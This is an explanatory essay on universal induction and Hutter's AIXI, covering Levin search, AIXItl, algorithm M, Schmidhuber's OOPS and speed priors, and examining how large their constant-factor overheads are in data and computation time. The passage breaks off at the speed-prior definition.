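# Is Universal Induction Impractical? The Constant Factor in Hutter's AIXI and Learning from a Poor Reward Signal

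## What are universal induction and AIXI, and what does "constant factor" mean here?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced it in 2000 by combining two older ideas, universal induction and sequential decision theory. Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts data by averaging over all programs that could have produced the data seen so far, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI then uses sequential decision theory to choose the action with the greatest expected reward under those predictions. Hutter proposed it as a formal description of what an ideally intelligent agent would do with unlimited computing power.

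People usually object that AIXI may be optimal, but only up to constant factors so large that no machine will ever be able to do the computation they require. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) grant much of this in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored. They write that algorithms approximating AIXI exist and improve with more computation but remain impractical, and that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing resources for only linear gains.

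Still, the word "constant" in the objection covers at least three quantities, which take some mathematics to tell apart. One is a modest number of bits of data. The other two are numbers of computation steps, and they behave very differently from each other.

### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's theory is about predicting sequences. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that other problems of induction can be rephrased as continuing a sequence. Their examples include predicting tomorrow's weather, predicting the colour of the next raven, and sorting objects into classes.

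Most people would guess that a 0 comes next after 0101010101, as the rule "write 01 for ever" predicts. The rule "write 01 five times, then write 1 for ever" fits these ten bits equally well but predicts a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter trace two old approaches to such cases: Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps every consistent theory and gives the simpler ones more weight.

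To measure simplicity he needed a universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program. Choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language. The length of a program is then the number of bits it takes on that machine, and a change of machine alters the shortest lengths by at most the fixed size of an interpreter. Suppose that on some machine "write 01 for ever" takes 20 bits and the rule with the switch takes 30. (The figures are invented, but the rule with the switch must specify a count and a second pattern, so it will normally be longer.)

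The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the universal machine, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. If the shortest program that writes 010101… forever is 20 bits long, that sequence has a complexity of 20. A string of a million ones also has low complexity. A string of coin flips usually has no description shorter than itself.

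No program computes K in general, but a program can approach it from above by running more and more candidates for longer and longer and keeping the length of the shortest that has produced x. This estimate never rises, but there is no general way to tell whether a shorter candidate that is still running will eventually stop with x as its output.

The universal prior, written ξ, turns program lengths into probabilities:

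ξ(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

This is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when coin flips supply its program. Twenty flips produce a given 20-bit program about once in a million tries. In the example, the plain rule contributes 2^−20 and the rule with the switch contributes 2^−30, so the plain rule has 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two candidates, the chance of a 0 next would be 1,024 in 1,025. The real sum has infinitely many terms. One of them belongs to the shortest program for x, so ξ(x) is at least 2^−K(x), an inequality that most of what follows depends on.

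### What a long program costs in data

Let μ be the true rule behind the data, which may involve chance, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. At every step t, compare the probability that ξ gives to a 0 with the probability that μ gives to it, and square the difference. Solomonoff proved that the expected total of these squares, over an endless run of data, has a ceiling. In the form that Hutter (2003) gives in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, it reads

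Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ)

up to an additive constant that does not grow with the data. For an environment whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347.

The expected sum of squared errors is at most about 347 over all time. Each step at which ξ misses the true probability by 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 1,386. For misses of 0.1 or more, the expected number is at most about 34,700. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink to zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

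A prior weight of 2^−1000, roughly one over a 1 followed by 301 zeros, does little damage because it affects the error bound only through its logarithm. Hutter derives this bound for a deterministic sequence. If aₜ is the probability that ξ gives to the bit that actually comes at step t, the squared error (1 − aₜ)² is at most −½ ln aₜ. Summing over all steps gives −½ times the logarithm of the product of all the aₜ, and that product is the probability ξ gives to the whole sequence. This probability is at least 2^−K, so the total squared error is at most ½ · ln 2 · K. For a weight of 2^−1000, K is 1000 and the bound is about 347.

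Comparing two programs shows the same thing. Suppose the true program is 1,000 bits long and a 10-bit program gives even odds to every next bit. The shorter program starts with 2^990 times the weight of the true one. Each bit that the true program predicts correctly halves this ratio, so the two have equal weight after 990 bits, and after 1,000 the true program has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter one.

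Hutter also bounds the number of wrong guesses. If a predictor that knows μ from the start makes L errors, the universal predictor makes at most 2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2√(L · ln 2 · K(μ)) more. With K(μ) at 1,000 bits and a deterministic environment, that means at most 1,386 errors in total. If the environment is noisy enough that the informed predictor makes a million errors, the universal predictor makes at most about 54,000 more, or about 5 percent.

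A thousand bits is a small fraction of the data in one exchange with the world, which Hutter takes to be typically 2^16 (65,536) bits for an agent with something like a video camera for input. But only bits that the rival programs predict worse than the true one help rule them out, so an hour of footage of a blank wall does little. Nobody knows K(μ) for the real world, and it may well be much larger than 1,000 bits. The upper bound on total squared error grows only in proportion to K(μ), so a million-bit environment would raise it to about 347,000.

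All of this assumes that the values of ξ come free of charge.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI puts an agent on top of the predictor. Time runs in cycles. In cycle k the agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ and a number rₖ, the reward. Each candidate environment is now a program that takes actions in and gives percepts out, and it again has a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Looking ahead to a final cycle m, the horizon, AIXI performs the action

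aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(oₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(oₖrₖ … oₘrₘ | history, aₖ … aₘ)

The rule is easiest to read from the right. The last term is the probability of a particular sequence of future percepts, given the history so far and a sequence of future actions. AIXI obtains it by dropping every program that would have returned different percepts in the past and adding up the weights of the rest. The square brackets contain the total reward along that future.

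The formula then alternates between Σ and max. Σ averages over percepts because the agent does not control what the environment returns, while max selects the best of the actions the agent can choose. The two alternate because a later action may depend on percepts that arrive before it. After working back to the present, AIXI performs the first action of the best branch, receives a real percept and repeats the whole calculation.

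Hutter uses chess to show why an agent needs a horizon. If the only reward comes at the end of a won game, an agent that maximises only the next cycle's reward will play very badly. A horizon much longer than a typical game fixes this. AIXI also needs no separate rule for exploration. Genewein and colleagues explain that it favours actions that reduce uncertainty when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later, and stops exploring when it no longer expects this.

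AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In any single environment, an agent specialized for that environment can beat it.

Solomonoff's guarantee only partly extends from prediction to action, as Hutter acknowledges. In his example, there are N possible actions, where N is large, and exactly one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The right action follows no pattern, so K(μ) is about the logarithm of N. An agent that does not know the answer can only try one action after another, and in the worst case it fails N − 1 times, which is about 2^K(μ). If K(μ) is 20 bits, that means about a million failures, compared with fewer than thirty under the bound for prediction. No agent can do better, because the failures provide almost no information. If early percepts reveal the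 environment in some other way, the remaining complexity given those percepts may be only a few bits, and the exponential bound becomes small again.

So a predictor provably needs only about K bits of data to learn a long program, but an agent gets a similar result only where its experience is informative.

### Three things called a constant

The first candidate for the "constant" in the objection is the weight 2^−K in the prior, which is a factor in the true environment's starting probability. A predictor needs about K bits of evidence to overcome it, but no extra computing time.

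Constants in running time work differently. Suppose the best program for a task takes time T, and a universal method, which isn't given that program, takes c · T + d, where c is the multiplicative constant and d is the additive constant. If c is 2^20, about a million, and d is zero, a one-second job takes 12 days and a one-year job takes about a million years. If c is 1 and d is 2^20 seconds, the one-second job still takes 12 days, but the one-year job takes only a year and 12 days. The additive constant becomes negligible on long enough jobs, while the multiplicative constant slows every job by the same factor.

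The two are easy to confuse because the same expression appears in both. Computable methods such as Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel, and AIXItl, Hutter's cut-down version of AIXI, have running times with a factor that doubles for every extra bit of program length. For programs of 1,000 bits, that factor is 2^1000, or about 10^301 times the work. As a ratio of prior weights, 2^1000 takes only a thousand informative bits of data to overcome, because the data needed grows with the logarithm of the ratio. The speed of Solomonoff's convergence therefore doesn't answer a complaint about computing time, and the astronomically small prior weight of a realistic world doesn't show that learning it would take an astronomical amount of data.

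### AIXI has no running time to multiply

Another problem with the usual form of the objection is that AIXI has no running time, because no program computes it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof of this for every choice of universal machine.

Suppose that some program computed AIXI's actions. Then one could write an environment that uses a copy of that program to predict AIXI's next action and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes it. Once the agent does anything else, the reward is 1 forever. This environment is also a program, so it has some positive weight w in the prior. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so as the zeros accumulate, the reward it expects (on a scale from 0 to 1) falls towards 0 and eventually below w. But the expected reward for deviating is at least w, since an environment with that much weight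 would then give full reward. An agent that maximises expected reward would therefore deviate, so the program does not compute AIXI's actions.

A weaker property, limit computability, might still make AIXI usable as a target. A function is limit computable if some algorithm can be stopped at any time to give a provisional answer, and that answer comes close to the right one once the algorithm has run long enough. Nobody knows how long that is. Universal induction on its own is limit computable. A program can approach the prior from below by adding 2^−ℓ(p) each time it finds another program p whose output begins with the data. A prediction is a ratio of two such sums, so the estimate may rise and fall before it converges.

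Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. AIXI in its original form is not limit computable, at least for some universal machines, partly because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, either will do, but determining that they are equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values.

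The other cause is how Hutter originally defined value over an infinite horizon, which counted reward only in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter illustrate the problem with an environment in which one action earns a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while the other earns a tiny reward and the environment continues for ever without further reward. The original definition favours the action with the tiny reward.

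Leike and Hutter fix both faults by counting all the reward that the agent actually obtains, including in futures that end, and by accepting an agent whose expected reward always stays within a small margin ε of the best possible. The result is an ε-optimal version of AIXI that is limit computable and has an infinite horizon. They regard the concession as mild because the margin can shrink towards zero over time. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that its own stronger result about some value functions does not directly improve on this one.

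Limit computability still provides no running time. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines even the ε-optimal agent is not computable, so no program can compute its actions and signal that it has finished. An engineer who ran the anytime algorithm would have a current best answer but no general way to know whether running it longer would change that answer. This is worse than a large constant factor, which at least multiplies a definite quantity. Complaints about the size of the constant must therefore be about computable substitutes for AIXI. The standard one is AIXItl, which Hutter says has a computation time of order t · 2^l for policies of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle.

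## How much computation does a universal method need?

The factor 2^l in AIXItl's running time comes from Levin search, an older and simpler method that works on problems whose answers are easy to check. Hutter built on the same idea in AIXItl, which is for agents, and in an algorithm that speeds up any well-defined computation. Both also search through mathematical proofs, which takes even more computation than searching through programs.

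### Levin search

The computer scientist Leonid Levin submitted the method for publication in the Soviet Union in 1972. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat’s Theorem*, an article based on a 2021 talk, Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought optimality up to a constant factor was too abstract for the question at hand. Kolmogorov's criticism is an early version of the objection to AIXI.

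Levin search solves inversion problems, where the task is to find some y with g(y) = x, given a target x and a function g that is quick to compute. Factoring a product of two primes is an example, because multiplying the primes is quick. Searching for a proof is another, because checking a proof is mechanical.

The method runs all programs in parallel and gives a program p of length l(p) a fraction 2^−l(p) of the machine's time. Whenever a program prints a candidate y, the search computes g(y) and stops if the result is x. Suppose that p, running alone, would find and check an answer in T steps. With its fraction of the machine it gets there after 2^l(p) · T steps in total, unless another program gets there sooner. So

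total time ≤ 2^l(p) · (running time of p on x + time to check its answer)

and this holds for every program p that solves the problem, although nobody needs to know p beforehand. The fractions must add up to at most 1, since there is only one machine to divide. They do so if no program is the beginning of another, a coding rule that forces the sum of all the 2^−l(p) to stay at or below 1.

A real computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, so it has to run them in turns. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in phases with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, and includes Solomonoff's proof of its running time. In a phase with budget t, the search runs every program p of up to log₂ t bits from the beginning, for at most t · 2^−l(p) steps, where l(p) is the program's length in bits, so the phase takes at most t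 steps in total. If the search succeeds in the phase with budget T, all the phases together take at most 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T. Restarting the programs in every phase therefore adds only a factor of 2, and the total is below 2^(l(p)+1) times the number of steps allotted to the successful program p in the last phase. That allotment can be almost twice what p needed, so a safer bound on the total is 2^(l(p)+2) times the number of steps p needed.

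The search can find an answer through a longer program first if that program is fast enough. Suppose a 10-bit program solves a problem in 100,000 steps and a 20-bit program solves it in 1,000. The search reaches the shorter program's answer after about 100 million steps (2^10 × 100,000) and the longer program's after about a billion (2^20 × 1,000). Ten extra bits multiply the search time by 1,024, so the longer program would have to be more than 1,024 times faster to finish first. Levin combines length and running time into a single number, the length of the program plus the logarithm of its running time, and his search goes through candidate answers in increasing order of that number. This measure applies to single problems as well as to families of them, so one can ask, for example, how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's theorem.

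One of the programs that Levin search runs prints the answer directly. For an n-bit answer, this program is a little over n bits long, so Levin search is never enormously worse than trying all n-bit answers in turn. If a single program p solves every instance of a problem, the factor 2^l(p) is the same for every instance. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, restate the bound in their theory of agents based on language models and remark that the constant "can be astronomically large". They point out that with a reliable check, brute force always finds an answer eventually, and the only difficulty is time.

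*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the same phases with any probability distribution P over programs in place of the weights 2^−l(p). Phase i then runs each program p for at most 2^i · P(p) steps, and the factor is about 1/P(p). Many methods reduce this overhead by giving useful programs a higher probability.

Two methods can both be "optimal up to a constant" and have very different constants. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) compares the phased version with a variant called SIMPLE, which puts all programs in a list. SIMPLE runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, so the k-th program runs about 2^k times slower than it would alone. A 20-bit program may be around the millionth in the list, so its factor would be about 2^1,000,000, compared with about 2^20 in the phased version.

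Yet SIMPLE is also optimal up to a constant in Hutter's analysis, even with respect to k. The phased search is a program on the list, so SIMPLE runs it at a fixed fraction of full speed and is slower by at most a fixed factor. Hutter adds that this factor is rather large and recommends the phased search in practice.

Levin search needs a quick and correct way to check solutions, because most programs print nonsense that the search has to reject. (A later section discusses the further damage an unreliable check does.) Hutter points out that many problems do not have this form, including matrix multiplication and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, nobody can give an agent a quick function that determines whether its last action was the best one available.

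### Exhaustive planning

Hutter first tries to make AIXI computable by keeping its formula but limiting the environments it considers. He includes only environment programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, weights them by length as before, and applies AIXI's alternating sums and maxima. Evaluating this limited prior once for a given history takes time proportional to 2^l · t, because there are about 2^l programs to run, each for up to t steps.

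Alternating between actions and percepts also adds computation, which grows exponentially with the horizon. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible percepts, each cycle of lookahead multiplies the number of futures by 64. A horizon of 10 cycles gives 64^10, or about 10^18 branches, and a horizon of 20 gives about 10^36. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) calls the computing time of this full-width calculation "unacceptable for all but tiny values" of the horizon.

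Sixteen percepts is also very few. Hutter's typical figure is 65,536 bits per cycle, which allows 2^65,536 possible percepts. That number has nearly 20,000 digits, so an agent could not list the possible outcomes of even one action.

This computation comes from planning by enumeration, not from universality. A planner that knew the true environment would have to search the same branches if it planned this way, and the agent with the shortened prior takes about 2^l times as long as that planner. Hutter considers the comparison worthless in practice even if the factor 2^l did not matter. In chess, it would guarantee only that the agent beats players who search all lines of play by brute force within time t, and such players are very poor for any reasonable t.

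*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) samples futures at random instead of enumerating them all, and it considers only a restricted class of environments. Even so, its way of weighing exploration against immediate reward is intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small, so its agent needs an extra rule of thumb for exploring.

### AIXItl searches over policies

Ideally, an agent would use time t per cycle and do at least as well as every other agent that uses time t. Hutter suspects that no such agent exists, so he aims for one that uses time c · t, with c = 2^l. This agent runs all policies of at most l bits and follows the best of them.

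A policy can use any planning method that fits in l bits and runs within its t steps, including heuristics and stored openings. This is why AIXItl's running time has no separate factor for planning. It also means that AIXItl can plan no better than the best policy within those limits.

The difficult part is deciding which policy to follow. The agent should judge a policy p by the future reward it can expect under the universal prior if it continues with p, but no program can compute that value. Hutter therefore requires each policy to print an action and an estimate wₖ of that reward in every cycle k. Without some control on these estimates, the agent couldn't safely follow the policy with the highest one, because a worthless policy that always printed a huge number would always be chosen.

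So AIXItl admits a policy only with a proof that its estimates are never too high. The property is called VA(p), for "valid approximation", and it requires

wₖ ≤ V(p, history) for every cycle k and every possible history

where V is the true expected reward under the universal prior. Proving this can be possible even though V is uncomputable, because V, like the universal prior, can be approached from below. A policy can add up the weighted rewards from finitely many environment programs, and whatever it has left out can only increase the sum, provided that rewards are never negative, which Hutter assumes. A cautious policy can also print wₖ = 0 whenever it has no guarantee for anything higher, and then VA(p) is easy to prove from its structure.

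The algorithm limits the length of a policy to l, its running time per cycle to t, and the length of a proof to l_P.

1. Write out every binary string of l_P bits and read it as a proof in a fixed formal system. Keep each policy p for which some string proves VA(p).
2. Discard every policy longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. A policy that has not answered after t steps in some cycle gets the estimate 0 and an arbitrary action for that cycle.
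4. In each cycle, run all remaining policies on the history so far. They keep their working memory from earlier cycles.
5. Perform the action of the policy with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 4.

Steps 1 to 3 happen once. There are 2^l_P strings, and checking one takes time of order l_P², so the set-up time is of order l_P² · 2^l_P. Each later cycle runs at most about 2^l policies for t steps each, which gives the familiar t · 2^l. The program text of AIXItl, by contrast, is tiny. It consists of a fixed part and the three limits, so its length grows with the logarithms of the limits.

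Under the optimality theorem, AIXItl's reward estimate is at least as high, in every cycle and after every history, as that of any policy that has at most l bits, uses at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) of at most l_P bits. The theorem ranks agents by the reward they can justify in advance and does not directly compare the reward they go on to collect, so it is narrower than a summary such as "the best agent with time t and length l" suggests. The theorem follows almost immediately from the construction, because AIXItl selects the highest estimate from a set that contains all these policies.

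A policy that acts very well but outputs wₖ = 0 therefore loses to a mediocre one that can justify an estimate of 0.3. Hutter acknowledges this, but doubts that, above some level of complexity, a policy could find good actions without something like a justification for them. He concedes that the justification might not translate into a good bound on V in reasonable time. Some policies may also satisfy VA(p) but have no proof of it, or only a proof longer than l_P.

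Another weakness is that AIXItl can switch policies from one cycle to the next, and the new policy then has to continue from a position the old one produced. Hutter compares this to taking over from another chess player, which is usually hard in the middle of a game and easy between games.

Hutter mentions the factor 2^l only briefly, as a "well-known drawback" of methods of this kind, and says that a direct implementation would at best work in toy environments. The set-up takes even more computation, because a proof about a policy will normally be much longer than the policy, so l_P is much larger than l. If policies can be up to 100 bits long and run for a billion steps per cycle, and proofs can be up to 1,000 bits long, each cycle takes about 10^39 steps and the set-up about 10^307. The agent would have to run for about 10^268 cycles before they had taken as many steps as the set-up. The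 figure t · 2^l in Hutter's abstract omits the set-up, and therefore most of the computation.

He makes the same point with the example of a coded message. In the RSA cipher, anyone who knows the two prime factors of the public key can decrypt a message quickly. The instruction "factor the key, then decrypt" is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, but carrying it out is extremely slow. AIXItl could factor the key once during set-up and decrypt easily afterwards, but no practical set-up time is long enough.

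Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach that of AIXI "in some sense" as all three limits grow. Given a later result by Leike and Hutter, we can expect this in general only for the version that allows a small margin of error.

Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, objects to AIXItl's limits because nobody knows beforehand how long a program the universe requires. The paper describes them as limits on models of the environment. That description fits the shortened prior that Hutter tried and rejected, but AIXItl limits policies, and its value V still refers to the full universal prior. Katayama's alternative sets no limit on length and writes environments in languages whose programs always terminate, so the value of each action can be computed to any precision. This result establishes computability but doesn't remove the exponential number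 of branches, because the formula keeps AIXI's alternating sums and maxima.

### A factor of 5 and a huge additive constant

In 2002 Hutter published an algorithm, M, that takes a program or formal specification p\* and computes the same function almost as fast as the fastest program that provably computes it. M's multiplicative constant is only 5. In a footnote to his 2003 treatise, Hutter describes M as an elegant theoretical way to remove AIXItl's factor 2^l.

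M divides the machine among three processes that run at the same time.

- Process A gets 10 percent. It goes through all proofs in a formal system. When a proof establishes that some program p computes the same function as p\* and that p never takes longer than a bound t_p, A puts the pair (p, t_p) on a list.
- Process B gets 10 percent. For the actual input x, it computes the time bounds of all the pairs on the list in parallel, and gives each pair a share of 2^−(l(p)+l(t_p)), as in Levin search. It keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
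- Process C gets 80 percent. It runs that program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and starts afresh each time with whichever program has the lowest bound by then. When a run finishes, C prints the result and everything stops.

For every program p that has such a proof, the running time of M on x is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_tp(x) + c_p

where time_tp(x) is the time needed to compute the bound t_p(x), which is often much shorter than running p. The two constants are

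d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))

c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²)

Each term comes from one of the processes. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) proofs of up to l bits, and checking one takes time of order l², because each line may have to be compared with all the earlier ones. A has 10 percent of the machine, so it needs up to ten times the total checking time. B also has 10 percent and gives the computation of t_p(x) a share of 2^−(l(p)+l(t_p)) of that, so the computation takes 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time_tp(x). C's doubling runs can delay the end to four times the time at which B is ready, which raises the factor of 10 to 40. If the final run takes longest, the doubling runs add up to at most 4 · t_p(x) steps, which take C 5 · t_p(x) with 80 percent of the machine. Giving C a larger share brings the 5 down towards 4, but the other constants grow in proportion as the shares of A and B shrink.

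Levin search runs every program on the input, so its exponential factor multiplies the running time. M's factor is small because M does the exponential work on proofs, which do not depend on x, and then runs one program at a time. A can also save its state between inputs, so c_p adds to M's running time only on the first input.

But the exponent is also bigger, because a proof about p has to include p and so is generally longer than p. For a problem that both methods can handle, with a 100-bit program and a 1,000-bit proof, Levin search multiplies the program's running time by 2^100, or about 10^30. M multiplies it by 5 and adds more than 10^302 steps. M's guarantee is better only if the program itself needs more than about 10^272 steps.

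Hutter himself calls the bounds on c_p and d_p "tremendous" and says that the additive constant somewhat spoils the practical use of M. He offers the paper as another warning about notation that hides constants, and notes that even 10^42 is O(1) in that notation.

Hutter illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. If a much faster undiscovered method exists, such as one that takes d · n² · log n steps, M is guaranteed to take at most about five times as long as that method, plus a constant, on large enough matrices. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, though, the matrices must have roughly 10^100 rows to be large enough. On smaller matrices, the standard method would finish before A reached the proof.

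However, an actual run of M on a small matrix would not last 10^302 steps, because C starts by running p\* and continues until A and B supply another program. If p\* is a working program, M would return the same answer as p\* on any input of practical size, taking up to about five times as long. The additive constant is the wait for an improvement. If p\* is only a specification, M has nothing useful to run in the meantime, so the wait is unavoidable.

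The factor of 5 also requires a time bound that is quick to compute. Hutter mentions the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, as a case where programs are provably correct but have no good, easily computed bound. A program's actual running time can still serve as its bound, but computing the bound then takes as long as running the program, and the multiplicative constant becomes 5 + d_p. For a 20-bit program whose bound also takes 20 bits to write down, this constant is about 4 × 10^13.

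M has to ignore programs that have no proof of correctness. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that for some problems every program has a faster one, so no program is the fastest. Hutter thinks the restriction is often mild, because people who invent algorithms for well-specified problems usually prove that they work. He says his theorem about M does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

Chedid claims to have removed the additive constant, but his analysis leaves out the time the algorithm needs to find the proof. The algorithm searches proofs in phases with doubling budgets, as Levin search does with programs, and he puts its running time at t_p(x) times a factor of order l(proof)². For a 1,000-bit proof, that would be a factor of about a million and no additive constant. He assumes that the search stops at a budget no larger than t_p(x). But in a phase with budget t, the algorithm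 writes down only the first t · 2^−l(proof) characters of a proof, so it cannot finish a 1,000-bit proof until t exceeds about 10^304.

### The overheads in numbers

The table assumes a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers. It ignores small factors such as those from restarting and treats "of order" as "equal to".

| Method | Case | Steps | Time |
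|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 20-bit program that needs 10^9 steps | 10^15 | a thousandth of a second |
| Levin search | 50-bit program that needs 10^9 steps | 10^24 | 13 days |
| Levin search | 100-bit program that needs 10^9 steps | 10^39 | 4 × 10^13 years |
| AIXItl, one cycle | 2^100 policies, one step each | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| AIXItl, set-up | proofs of 1,000 bits | 10^307 | over 10^281 years |
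| M, constant c_p | 1,000-bit proof, without the squared term | over 10^302 | over 10^277 years |
| Exhaustive planning | 4 actions, 16 percepts, horizon 10 | 10^18 | about a second |
| Exhaustive planning | the same, horizon 20 | 10^36 | 42 billion years |

The 20-bit case multiplies the computation by only about a million, which a modern machine can easily handle. But 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. A hundred bits is about twelve characters, and 1,000 bits is 125, which is very little for a formal proof about a program's behaviour. Realistic proofs would make the set-up of AIXItl and the constant c_p much larger than the table shows.

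A machine a thousand times faster lets Levin search reach programs only ten bits longer in the same time. The choice of programming language can matter just as much. If one language needs thirty more bits than another to express the same program, Levin search takes a billion times longer to find it in the first language.

All these figures describe particular constructions. Nobody has proved that every universal method must have constants this large, and Levin doubts that they must. He considers the task of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, a problem to which all other inversion problems reduce. It is known that some algorithm for this task cannot be beaten by more than a constant factor. Levin asks whether there is one that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten, even on a chosen infinite set of networks. He notes that human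 brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet prove Fermat's theorem. He therefore thinks, though he calls it "just a feeling", that they must contain some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing, with a built-in language that wastes few bits.

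## How far has the overhead been cut, and what was given up?

Levin search is much faster in a language that makes the right program short, and such a language can be learned from problems already solved. Researchers have also cut the overhead by giving less weight to slow programs, by considering a smaller class of environments, or by training a neural network beforehand to make the predictions.

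### Reusing earlier solutions

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) in 2002 to solve a sequence of tasks. Like the phased version of Levin search, it gives each program time in proportion to its probability. When a program solves the current task, OOPS stores it permanently, and later programs can call it or copy and edit it. On each new task, OOPS divides its search time equally between programs that begin with the latest successful one and fresh programs.

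OOPS builds programs one instruction at a time and runs them as they grow, so a program's first few instructions can make certain others more likely to come next.

If a program p solves the task in k steps and has probability P(p) given everything stored so far, OOPS needs at most about 8k/P(p) steps. The 8 comes from three factors of 2, one for dividing the time between old and fresh programs, one for repeatedly doubling the time budget, and one for resetting the memory after each failure. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* allows for a factor of up to about 100 on real hardware. Schmidhuber calls this kind of guarantee bias-optimality, and *The New AI* recommends it because, unlike optimality up to a constant, it does not ignore huge slowdowns. But the exponential factor remains in 1/P(p), and OOPS can reduce it only if experience raises P(p).

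Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, n disks of different sizes start on one of three pegs, and the player must move them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks, but the program that generates these moves is short. It moves the top n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. The search gets no credit for partial progress.

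When given the puzzle alone, the search ran for a week on a personal computer and found no program that worked for more than three disks. Schmidhuber therefore put 30 easier tasks first, in which a program had to write n ones followed by n twos, for n from 1 to 30. The language now had 73 basic instructions, and the computer performed one to two million steps a second.

The search solved the first of these tasks in less than a second. Up to n = 5, it used longer and longer extensions of its first program. At n = 6, after about 0.3 days, it found a short recursive program that works for every n, and the other 24 tasks took about 20 milliseconds. It then started on the Hanoi tasks and solved the one-disk task almost at once. Two disks took more than a day. After about three days in total, it found a program for three disks that works for any number, and it spent much of the fourth day running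 that program for up to 30 disks. By the end, the search had tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that conventional planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks.

The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probability of every instruction in the stored program for ones and twos, including those for defining and calling a procedure, which occur again among the other seven. This gives the whole program a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11. Without the first three, the seven that solve the puzzle had a probability of only 4.5 × 10^−14. Learning the easier tasks first therefore cut the length of the solution from about 44 bits to 33. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, taking days instead of several years. He calculated the speed-up from the probabilities because nobody ran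 the slower search to its end.

Much of the remaining help came from Schmidhuber. He supplied an instruction for moving a disk and two for exchanging the roles of pegs, and he raised the probabilities of the Hanoi instructions by hand before those tasks began. He also points out that a search using a language with only the seven instructions needed, in which the program has about 20 bits, would have found the ten-disk solution within an hour without any easier tasks. A well-chosen language would therefore have saved more time than the experience did, but it would not have been universal.

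OOPS keeps its language universal, so in principle it can reach any program. But it needs a teacher to supply a series of easier tasks leading up to a hard one, because it does not invent them itself. A badly chosen series can take longer than the hard task alone. OOPS also has to undo the effects of every program that fails, which is possible in a simulation but may not be with a physical robot. Schmidhuber concedes that without these resets the method loses its theoretical foundation.

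More hardware helps only slowly. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* assumed that computers would become about a thousand times faster per decade for the same money. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run gain in computation per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, or 58 times a decade. At that rate, a machine of the same price has gained about 14 bits of program length since 2002, not much more than the 11 bits that OOPS gained from the easier tasks. Rising investment multiplies computation by about another 2.5 a year, but the two together still add less than two bits a year. Schmidhuber also calculates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running as fast as physics allows, might need only a minute to find an extra 200-bit program that takes 10^20 steps. He expects extra programs of 300 bits to remain out of reach for centuries.

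### Giving less weight to slow programs

In Solomonoff's prior, a short program counts fully even if it takes a billion years to print the data. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, also from 2002, gives such a program very little weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, were the first to establish how well such a prior predicts and how much computation it needs. They also introduced a variant that is easier to write down:

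S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

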